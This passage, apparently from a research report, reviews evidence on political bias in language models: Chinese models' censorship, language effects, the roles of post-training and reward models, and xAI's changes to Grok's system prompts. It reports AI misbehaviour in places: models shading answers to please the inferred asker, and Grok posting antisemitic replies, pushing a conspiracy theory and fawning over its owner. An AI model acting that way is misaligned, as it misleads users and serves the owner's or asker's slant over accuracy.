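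Pan and Xu's inaccuracy rate combines omission, denial and fabrication, so DeepSeek's 22 percent is not the rate at which it made false statements. Fabrication is not necessarily censorship, because a model trained on almost no text about Liu Xiaobo may invent a biography for him, as models do for other obscure people.

The researchers considered whether Chinese models refused more often because they were weaker or because they had learned from different text. They compared the results with those for 30 less sensitive questions, where the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller. This is good evidence against a general technical weakness, but weaker evidence against an effect of the training text. Chinese censors remove writing about dissidents and protests but leave less sensitive subjects online, so the gaps in the models' knowledge should also be smaller on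 the 30 questions. The keywords used to identify refusals included the Chinese for "I do not know", so the refusal rate may include answers where the model did not know.

ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models released before the Measures took effect, refused least. This fits the idea that the Measures increased refusals, but ChatGLM also came from a university, which could explain its openness equally well. Pan and Xu say that their study can't establish that regulation caused the censorship. Their figures come from APIs, so they don't capture what happened in manual tests of the Ernie Bot app, which sometimes erased a whole conversation.

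Users may find endorsement harder to notice than refusal because they get a fluent answer. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 contested issues, wording each question three ways. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, sided with the Chinese government on all five questions about China, which concerned minority rights, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands. The other eight models opposed the government's position on minority rights, Xinjiang and the South China Sea. Gemini and Mistral agreed with DeepSeek on Tibet, and Mistral also agreed with it on the artificial islands.

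The researchers then added an opposing argument, gave arguments for both sides, reversed the question or translated it. DeepSeek's position never changed on four of the five China questions. Its answer on Xinjiang changed under two of the four methods, according to the researchers' own counts, although they write that it never departed from its pro-government positions. The results are still strong evidence of a consistent tendency in this model, but they don't show how Chinese models behave in general, since the study included only one.

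In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of open questions to a much larger group of models for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model refused many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. An auditor who repeated only Pan and Xu's refusal count could therefore wrongly conclude that Chinese models had become freer. Some models did criticize the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others.

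Ozerov's measure of "pro-China lean" combines agreement with official positions, a positive description of the Chinese government from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, and support for government authority. A model that defended strong government everywhere would score as pro-China even if it did not favor China over other countries. When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, scores sometimes changed substantially, and the models reasoned much more often about what the tester expected.

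### Developer or language?

A Chinese model's support for Beijing could come from its developer's choices or from the Chinese text it was trained on. Auditors can begin to separate these by asking one model the same question in two languages. Both answers come from the same developer and training, so only the language can explain a consistent difference.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models were more positive about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). American companies developed both, so China's rules for its own developers are an unlikely cause. State-controlled media in the training text are a better explanation, and they would let a government influence models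 it doesn't regulate. Consistent with this, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested, using a classifier that could recognize sanitized Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy.

The language effect also appears outside China. Alali and colleagues looked at seven disputes between countries with different languages. In 36.7 percent of cases, the models switched sides when the language changed. GPT-4o mini supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish. The researchers used machine translation, so changes in wording may have contributed to some of the switches.

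Language can also affect answers by giving the model information about the user. A model may treat a question in Chinese as coming from someone in mainland China and adjust its answer, much as the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study did for a conservative Republican. Ozerov tested this by adding a system prompt stating that a company in a particular country was using the model. Some models gave answers more favorable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. Part of the language effect may therefore be accommodation, which an auditor can check by changing the stated location while keeping the language the same.

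Comparing two models in the same language shows the combined effect of everything their developers did differently. In Pan and Xu's study, every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models, so language alone can't explain the refusals. But prompting in English doesn't remove the effect of Chinese training text, because a model may carry what it learned in one language into another. A Chinese developer that used more Chinese text could unintentionally produce a model that is more pro-China in both languages.

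A better test of the training text compares a base model with the finished chat model built from it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven families of small open-weight models, four of them Chinese. Each scenario describes a clash between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and the model must choose which acted more justifiably. The researchers also asked which acted less justifiably, swapped the countries' roles and reversed the order of the answers. They measured the preference for China in log-odds:

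preference = ln(probability of choosing China / probability of choosing the other country)

Zero means no preference. The results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 show how the comparison separates the effects of later training and prompt language.

| Qwen 2.5 | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Effect of switching to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.15 | −0.02 | +0.13 |
| Chat model | +2.91 | +1.92 | −0.99 |
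| Effect of post-training | +3.06 | +1.94 | – |

The base model had almost no preference in either language, while the chat model favored China by odds of about 18 to 1 in English. Both models had learned from the same initial text, so post-training must have created the preference or brought it out. Switching to Chinese made the chat model less favorable to China, the opposite of what the language explanation predicts.

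Qwen was the only chat model that clearly favored China, however. Post-training moved six of the seven model families in the direction Bladon and Bent expected from the developer's home region, which for Western developers meant away from China. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which became slightly less favorable to China. Six out of seven is not statistically significant (p = 0.125), but a test that also used the size of the shifts gave a significant result (p = 0.032).

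The size of Qwen's preference also depended on the format. When the models could give their reasons before choosing, Qwen picked China hardly more often than China's opponents (+0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1), although its underlying probabilities still favored China somewhat. The scenarios left out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen, the topics where Chinese law matters most. The study is therefore good evidence that post-training can change a model's preference between countries, but it doesn't establish what its title suggests, that the training text is harmless. It also doesn't show whether Alibaba intended the change.

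Whether the language of the question or the choice of model matters more may depend on the subject. In *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ*, Герцен describes Russian research on cultural values in which the language affected the answer more than the model did. Pan and Xu found the reverse for refusals on Chinese politics. That would make sense if cultural attitudes come mainly from the training text in each language and political restrictions come mainly from the developer.

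### How far models reflect their creators

Buyl and colleagues showed that models from different places describe political figures differently, mostly in the directions one would expect. They did not measure what the models' creators believe, so their title is stronger than their evidence. "Creators" in the title could mean a company's owners, its engineers, the people who rate answers or the state that regulates them, and these groups may disagree.

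The claim is weakest for domestic policy and general values. Barmettler found no detectable effect of the developer's country on answers to Swiss policy questions, and *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found American values in Chinese models. Neither result conflicts with the findings on Xinjiang or Hong Kong. China's rules protect the state and its official positions, so they give developers no reason to shape a model's answers on issues such as a Swiss minimum wage.

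American models do not show an equivalent loyalty to their own government. In Alali and colleagues' study, all nine models, including the seven from American companies, agreed that US foreign policy is imperialist. If models generally favored their home country, the American ones would have disagreed. The contrast with DeepSeek is consistent with legal pressure mattering more than national origin, but one Chinese model is not enough to establish this.

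Chinese developers' models differ from one another, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to a particular model. Qwen and Yi moved in opposite directions in post-training, and Baidu's and Alibaba's models differed in how they rated political figures. Ozerov found that versions of Qwen retrained by other developers were less pro-China, but that the original lean sometimes reappeared. Running Chinese models as coding agents also usually reduced their pro-China lean. A company choosing a model should therefore test the exact version it plans to use, in its users' languages and on its own tasks.

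Tests of routine work are useful because users may not be looking for politics there. Ozerov found that models inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China in some ordinary tasks. OpenAI's latest image model was among them, so a buyer can't avoid the problem just by choosing an American product.

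## Tracing a lean to training

There are four ways to find out where in training a lean arose. One is to compare a base model with the chat model built from it, as Bladon and Bent did for Qwen. None of the four shows on its own who caused the lean or whether anyone intended it.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What it leaves confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and post-trained model | The combined effect of all post-training | Which step mattered, and whether the base model had a lean that the test missed |
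| Successive releases | When the answers changed | Text, raters, rules and model size may all have changed together |
| Reward model, scored directly | What preference training rewards, without refusals or evasive answers | Whether the preference comes from the raters or from the language model underneath |
| Same model with and without its system prompt | The effect of the standing instructions | Every earlier step, since all of them are in the weights |

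### Before and after post-training

Researchers began to suspect post-training in 2023, when Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans in Pew surveys. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, models trained only on internet text tended towards the views of conservative, less educated and lower-income people, while models refined with human feedback tended towards those of liberal, more educated and higher-income people. Those models are long out of date, but most newer comparisons found a shift in the same direction.

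Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, gave 11 models 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey. Each statement came in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning, and the researchers combined each of these with ten different openings. They scored the answers as

lean = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

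where net agreement is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. The scale runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Base models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families scored around zero, and their instruction-tuned versions scored well to the left.

A score of zero means little for a base model, though, because a model that agreed with every statement or answered at random would also score zero. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing when prompted for its opinion and strongly right-wing when prompted with "please respond". Post-training doesn't always produce a strong lean, since the post-trained GPT-4 was also close to the centre.

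*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) placed models on the same scale as respondents to a large US election survey. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Post-training moved Qwen 2.5 7B left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. All three ended near −2.75, close to the average for strong Democrats. Llama moved least because its base version was already at −1.73.

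The researchers also reversed the order of the answer options. They dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always picked whichever option came first. The other three passed, which rules out answering by position but not a tendency to support any proposal they were asked about.

Other tests suggest that base models do have a lean. In *Hidden Persuaders*, three base models wrote more favorably about Biden's policies than about Trump's. On neutral questions, the gap was 0.127 for the base models and 0.184 for their instruction-tuned versions, so more than two thirds of it was there before post-training. On questions about the policies' drawbacks, post-training accounted for nearly all of the gap, which grew from 0.012 to 0.117.

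The size of the shift also depends on how the auditor gets a base model to answer. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) put example answers in the prompt, because the Llama and OLMo base models did not otherwise reply with yes or no. Instruction tuning then had a small or moderate effect on most questions and reversed the lean on a few, such as one about stay-at-home parenting. This result is consistent with the idea that part of the large shift in other studies comes from base models failing to answer properly. Such failures can't explain all of it, though. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (2024) had models write news articles, which base models can do without being asked a question, and only the instruction-tuned models showed a significant political shift.

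Accommodation is another confound, because some of the leftward shift could come from post-training making a model more likely to give the answer it expects the asker to want. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, that was usually a Democratic answer.

### The text itself

Few developers publish their training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled nearly 1.4 million documents from the training data of three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1 in the pre-training data, 6.3 to 1 in OLMo's instruction examples and 4.5 to 1 in its preference data. Only about 5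 percent of the pre-training documents and 2.5 percent of the post-training documents leaned left or right.

OLMo 3 is the only one of the three models whose training stages are all public. Its base model already leaned the same way on policy issues as the finished model, though more weakly, so post-training seems to have amplified the lean. By contrast, Bladon and Bent found that Qwen's preference for China was absent from its base model, so a left-right lean and a national preference may well have different origins.

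Across eight policy areas, the positions in a model's training data had an average correlation of 0.88 with the model's own. Ceron and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish cause. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks because the four first-stage training collections had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model would match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own.

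*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) also tracked bias across OLMo 3's training stages, though its measure was not specifically political. Bias rose from 17.8 percent in the base model to 35.8 percent after instruction tuning and 51.5 percent by the end of post-training. Nearly all of the increase was in what the paper classes as shallow bias, while deep bias rose only from 9.8 to 12.6 percent.

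### What reward models prefer

In theory, training on a reward model's scores, r, changes the odds between a left-wing answer L and a right-wing answer R as follows:

ln(odds of L after training) = ln(odds of L before) + β × (r(L) − r(R))

where β sets how strongly training follows the reward. If the two answers start out equally likely and the last term equals 1, the odds become 2.7 to 1, and the model gives the left-wing answer 73 percent of the time. A fairly mild preference in the reward model can therefore produce a visible lean.

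Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used three publicly available reward models to score 13,855 matched pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements. All three scored the left-wing statements higher on average. The researchers then trained their own reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of facts and three sizes of base model, and removed the little political content they found in the facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models still scored left-wing statements higher.

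The cause is unknown. True and left-wing statements might share some feature of style, such as fewer negations, but a simple model using only short word sequences reproduced the lean on just one of the four sets. The lean was strongest on subjects such as climate and labor unions, and it reversed on taxes. GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements and may have written the left-wing ones more convincingly. The study shows that a developer can give a model a political preference while training it for something else, but given these uncertainties, it doesn't show that the truth has a left-wing bias.

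In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) identify the base model as a possible source of a lean. They trained reward models on identical preference data, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama favored words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favored words about love and relationships. Narrowing this gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and the gap was still large in two reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method on more than 630,000 pairs. These are not left-right political values, but the result means an auditor can't assume that a reward model's lean reflects its raters' opinions. In the equation above, the base model affects both terms on the right-hand side.

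Scoring reward models on survey questions gives a different result. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 Pew questions. The models most closely matched less educated people and people from the South, which would be unexpected of a left-wing model. Fulay and colleagues also tested one of the seven, UltraRM, so the difference in method probably explains part of the conflict. Elle converted the reward scores into a distribution of answers. A reward model with only slight preferences would produce a nearly even distribution, and its closest match would then be whichever group is most divided.

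### Moving a model's politics on purpose

Fine-tuning experiments come closest to showing what causes a lean, because the researcher chooses the data and holds everything else fixed. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that only two to three dozen instruction pairs can shift a model's political alignment.

The effect can also spread to subjects the training data doesn't cover. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics that were factually defensible and passed moderation. Left-leaning answers moved the model left on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, and right-leaning answers moved it right. Fine-tuning on workplace policy also had political effects on other subjects. When the researchers put the same examples in the prompt instead, the model shifted in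 the same direction, but by less. The fine-tuned models sometimes took extreme positions, including endorsing political violence.

Such experiments need a control, because fine-tuning on any data can change a questionnaire score. Kamal and colleagues found that Political Compass scores shifted significantly whatever the content of the training data. For Gemma, they shifted in 75 percent of cases with the target data and in the same share with the control data. A shift after training on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that the dataset's content caused it. Graham and colleagues' design is stronger because opposite data moved the same model in opposite directions.

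### Releases and system prompts

Comparing releases is often the only option with a commercial model. Barmettler compared 12 older models with their successors on Smartvote and found no common drift, with six moving in each direction. An individual model can still change a great deal, as Grok's answers on abortion did between versions 3 and 4.3, but the comparison doesn't show what caused the change.

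A system prompt is easier to test because the auditor can change it without changing the model. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, the odds that it would judge China's actions more justified fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1. Averaged over this question and its reverse, roughly half of the preference (in log-odds) remained, and that half must come from training. This test added an instruction instead of removing the company's own. Where a company publishes its prompts, auditors can remove them, and can also replay old ones, as with Grok.

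### By-product, written rules or deliberate aim

If a lean is a by-product of source text and raters, rival companies' models should be similar, because the companies collect much the same web pages and ask raters to reward much the same qualities. Research models with no commercial owner should lean the same way. The evidence for a general left lean fits this well. Models from many companies and countries clustered together on Smartvote, and OLMo's lean was present from its base model onwards. Falcon, Llama and Qwen, from the United Arab Emirates, the United States and China, ended up close together after post-training. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes the uniform lean it found to shared training text. But the models could also be similar because companies train on each other's outputs.

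*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that alignment training is bound to produce a left lean. This claim is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's position near the centre or Grok's answers on migration and gender.

Written behaviour rules would make models similar where the companies' rules agree and different where they don't. The rules probably explain whether a model takes a position better than which position it takes. Different instructions about giving opinions could account for GPT-5.5 readily taking a position on abortion when Claude declined, which shared training text can't easily explain. It would be odd for rules that demand neutrality to produce a left lean, unless rules on other matters, such as avoiding offence to minorities, spread into politics as the economics answers did for GPT-4.1. None of the studies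 above tested the effect of a rule directly by training two otherwise identical models, one with the rule and one without.

If owners shape a lean deliberately, their models should differ in the direction each owner wants, especially on subjects the owner cares about. Chinese models' answers about dissidents fit this, and so does Grok's position to the right of its competitors. The left lean that models share doesn't fit, since it also appeared in Gab's Arya, whose owner wanted the opposite. However, the similarity alone can't rule out that the companies all have a left-wing aim.

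Even a lean that suits the developer may be accidental. Bladon and Bent point out that training a model to be helpful or cautious could change its national preferences as a side effect. Qwen also favored an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and rated the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. Training on a list of approved positions on real disputes would not obviously produce these preferences, although narrow training can have broader effects than developers expect.

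The by-product account best explains the shared lean, while deliberate aims are more plausible for the exceptions. An unplanned lean can also become a choice over time, if a company measures it and releases the model without reducing it, even though it could.

### Closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not offer the base versions of their current flagship models, so outsiders cannot make the most informative comparison, between base and finished model, for the chatbots that most people use. An outsider can show that GPT-5.5 gives left-leaning answers under a particular prompt, but not whether its base model would have done the same, or whether the raters, the reward model or the written rules caused the lean. Open models from the same company are an imperfect substitute, because the company may have used different data and raters for them. Even a test without a system prompt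 is uncertain when the API adds hidden input, as Grok's does.

Access to the base model would still not reveal whether the developer intended a lean. An investigator could use it to show that post-training moved a model left by three points, but would need the instructions to raters, the training examples and the company's internal test results to find out whether anyone had wanted that shift or noticed it before release.

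## When a company changed its chatbot's politics: Grok, Gemini and how the changes were shown

Outsiders rarely see a company's training examples or its guidance to raters, but they have sometimes caught a company changing a chatbot's politics through its system prompt. Most of the known cases involve Grok. The evidence is most convincing when it includes the date of the change, the text of the instruction, a shift in the chatbot's answers and a public request from the owner for such a shift.

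Without a date for the change, a shift in the chatbot's answers could have come from a new model or from chance. Without the text of the instructions, nobody outside the company knows what the company told the model to do. An instruction without a measured shift shows only an attempt, because models don't always follow instructions. The owner's statement supplies a motive but doesn't prove that the owner ordered the change. Of the Grok episodes, only the July 2025 instructions about the media have all four kinds of evidence.

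### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

Days after xAI released Grok 3, users found an instruction in its system prompt, which xAI had left open to them, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, thinking it would help. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out.

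The employee may have been reacting to Grok 3's answers. *Grok Grok*, a post on LessWrong, describes the model as extremely anti-Trump and anti-Musk. Grok 3 had told some users that both men deserved the death penalty, which Babuschkin called a "really terrible and bad failure". Even without an order, the employee could have guessed that a correction would be welcome.

The text and xAI's confirmation show that someone at the company told Grok to shield the two men. There is less evidence of how this affected Grok's answers. Babuschkin confirmed that Grok had temporarily refused to use such sources, but nobody compared its answers from before and after the change. When Fortune questioned Grok, apparently after the reversal, it replied that Musk "amplifies disinformation", so the instruction seems to have had no lasting effect.

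### May 2025: South Africa

Early on May 14, Grok began telling X users about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a racist conspiracy theory, even when they had asked about something else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports xAI's explanation that someone had changed Grok's prompt on X without authorization, causing it to "provide a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change had bypassed its prompt review process and promised additional checks. The company did not say what had happened to the people involved.

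The date of this change is known and the shift is unmistakable, but xAI's explanation did not include the instruction itself. Grok gave some users its own version of the wording, which is poor evidence because a model can invent such an account. Futurism's *Thick as Thieves* notes that Musk believes in the theory. His belief is equally consistent with an order from him and with an employee acting on a guess about what he wanted.

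People noticed the change quickly because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. An instruction that affected only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to detect.

### July 2025: the media instructions and the antisemitic posts

In June 2025, an X user complained that Grok was too progressive because it said that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", as PolitiFact reports.

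Within days, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt, telling it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The Decoder dates the change to July 6, while Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, interviewed in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), dated it to Monday, July 7. The previous update, two months earlier, had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media.

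Users soon complained that Grok had moved right. In one reply, it said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. A few striking replies are weak evidence of a general shift, but the later New York Times analysis tested these same instructions.

On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies on X, sometimes without provocation from users. xAI said it was removing the posts and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). The company suspended Grok's replies that evening. The next day, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

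The new line about politically incorrect claims seemed the obvious cause, and the independent AI researcher Simon Willison initially guessed that the two published instructions were responsible. xAI's apology, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), said instead that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally restored some old instructions for the X version of Grok, and that these were live for 16 hours.

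xAI said that it had found the cause through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another had it reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third had it reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, according to xAI, they led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. On this account, much of the behaviour was an extreme form of accommodation.

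The explanation is specific and plausible, but outsiders can't check it because xAI did not publish the results of its experiments. Willison also found that the wording xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts, so anyone relying on that history would have studied the wrong instructions.

Willison also quotes Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt change could fully explain Grok's posts because similar changes don't make other companies' models produce Nazi content. If Bicking is right, the instructions exposed a weakness in Grok's training or safeguards that xAI's statement did not address. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) attributes the July posts to a rogue employee, but xAI gave that explanation for the February and May episodes.

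xAI temporarily withdrew the politically incorrect instruction. On July 11, it told Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On July 15, it restored an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers, according to The Decoder. An employee's unnoticed mistake can't explain this, because xAI put the instruction back a week after a scandal that had drawn attention to it.

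### Grok 4 and Musk's posts

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9. The data scientist Jeremy Howard soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a political question. Howard asked, "Who do you support in the Israel vs. Palestine conflict? One word answer only." According to Gizmodo, Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages, then answered "Israel".

Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he got the same behaviour on the first attempt. The visible summary of the model's reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, with the explanation that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". For another user, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides despite the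 one-word limit. The Decoder reports that Grok also looked up Musk's views on immigration, but not when someone asked about the best type of mango.

Willison found no hidden instruction to follow Musk. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which contained an instruction to seek sources representing all parties to a controversy. Neither that prompt nor the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. On July 15, xAI gave essentially the same explanation. It added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

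eWeek's article says that xAI had told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts. That conflicts with the prompt Willison retrieved, and the retrieved text is better evidence. It isn't conclusive, because a model can repeat its prompt incompletely, and the antisemitic posts had just shown that Grok on X could run on instructions missing from the public record. Even so, the accidental explanation fits the inconsistent results better than an order would.

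xAI fixed a related problem at the same time. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and answered "Hitler". The July 8 episode had therefore affected a new model through search, after xAI had removed the instructions that it blamed for the posts.

### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025, The New York Times published *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, the most systematic test of xAI's instructions. The reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. They used the API to repeat the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, so they could compare the prompts' effects without having saved Grok's answers at the time.

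By July 11, answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData quotes. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers significantly to the left, but that xAI reversed this within days.

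Some individual answers changed in line with Musk's complaints. With the May 16 prompt, Grok would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it replied that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On July 8, Grok said the number of genders was potentially infinite, but by July 11 it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

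WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes the case in which the owner stated most clearly what he wanted. Grok had told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", a favorite concern of his.

The pattern by subject is more informative than the overall count, because a general instruction to be more conservative should not have moved answers on abortion and discrimination to the left. More than half of the 41 answers (at least 21) moved right, and a third (about 14) moved left. If each of those 35 answers had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 30 percent of the time. Chance would be a less likely explanation if more than 21 moved right, and the size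 of the shifts also matters.

This also weakens a claim in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, written after the South Africa episode, that models ultimately say what their creators tell them to. xAI could change Grok's answers but couldn't reliably choose the direction, possibly because a prompt encouraging Grok to think independently made it rely more on views learned in training, which were probably left-leaning on social issues. The Times analysis didn't test this explanation.

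#### What replaying old prompts can show

As long as the model stays the same, replaying prompts gives strong evidence of cause, which audits of commercial chatbots seldom provide. But the public also experiences changes to the model. If s(model, prompt) is the average score for a given combination, then

total change = [s(old model, new prompt) − s(old model, old prompt)] + [s(new model, new prompt) − s(old model, new prompt)]

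The first bracket is the effect of the prompt on the old model, and the second is the effect of replacing the model. Suppose that, on a scale where higher numbers are further right, the old model scores 4 with the old prompt and 5 with the new one, and the new model scores 7 with the new prompt. The public would see a shift of 3 points, but running both prompts on the old model would show a shift of only 1. The distinction matters for July 2025 because xAI released Grok 4 in the middle of its prompt changes.

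Replaying also depends on having the right text. The lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts were not in its published prompts, so a replay of the published version for July 8 would have left them out. The API also doesn't reproduce the thread of posts that Grok sees on X. These gaps may explain why the replay with the May 16 prompt gave an evasive answer to the question about political violence, while a user on X in June had received the direct answer that annoyed Musk. The wording of the question or a change of prompt in between could also explain the difference.

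The Times also tested a version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses without the added instructions. On the same questions, its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, though other audits have found that those two lean left. The Decoder concludes that the slant of the public Grok comes from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports the idea that the instructions caused most of the difference. xAI wrote them deliberately, but not every effect was deliberate, since Grok's answers on social issues moved left while Musk was complaining that it was too "woke".

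### Instructions to xAI's raters

xAI has reportedly tried to influence Grok's politics through training as well. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, citing Business Insider, says that xAI instructs its internal reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. If xAI uses these reviews in training, any effect would remain after an auditor removed the system prompt.

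The Times result suggests that any such effect was small by the summer of 2025, at least on those 41 questions, because Grok without the added instructions resembled its competitors. The guidance might still have offset a stronger left lean from the training text, or influenced only later models. Audits through the API in 2026 placed Grok to the right of its rivals, which would fit a delayed effect of training, but other changes in training or hidden instructions in the API could also explain that result.

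The reported guidance is good evidence of what xAI wanted to change, but asking reviewers to challenge progressive answers is different from asking them to reward conservative ones. To judge how one-sided the guidance was, an investigator would need to know whether xAI also had reviewers challenge answers on conservative topics.

### Grok 4.20 and other later episodes

Later in 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly, ranking his mind above Isaac Newton's and calling him a better role model than Jesus, according to Futurism. Musk wrote on X that adversarial prompting had manipulated Grok into this. That is plausible, since users did compete to get absurd comparisons out of Grok, but it doesn't explain why the manipulation worked so easily.

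In February 2026, Musk promoted the new Grok 4.20 on the basis of its politics. In a February 17 post, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Other AI Platforms 'Weak Sauce'*, he called it "BASED" (slang for unapologetically outspoken) and the only AI that doesn't equivocate about whether America is on stolen land. Miller's (2026) *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* describes the screenshots of the chatbots' answers. Grok answered "No" to the stolen land question, ChatGPT and Claude answered yes, and Gemini called it complex. Grok also answered "No" when asked whether Trump was racist, while the other three declined to say yes or no. When asked whether Trump had been right to authorize a strike on Iran, Grok said yes, ChatGPT said no, and Gemini and Claude wouldn't choose. An xAI spokesperson called Grok "the only non-woke AI in existence".

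Musk made it very clear what he wanted, but the evidence that Grok shifted is poor. The screenshots show single answers that Musk and other users chose to share, with no comparison to earlier versions of Grok. When Futurism asked about stolen land, Grok gave a very different answer from the one Musk had posted. These accounts also do not identify an instruction that would explain the answers, so the cause could equally be the prompt, the training or chance.

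The Convovo election test of October 2026, which Antipov and others covered, is much better evidence that Grok and GPT differ. But it doesn't show that xAI changed anything, because it includes no earlier version of Grok for comparison.

### Google's image generator

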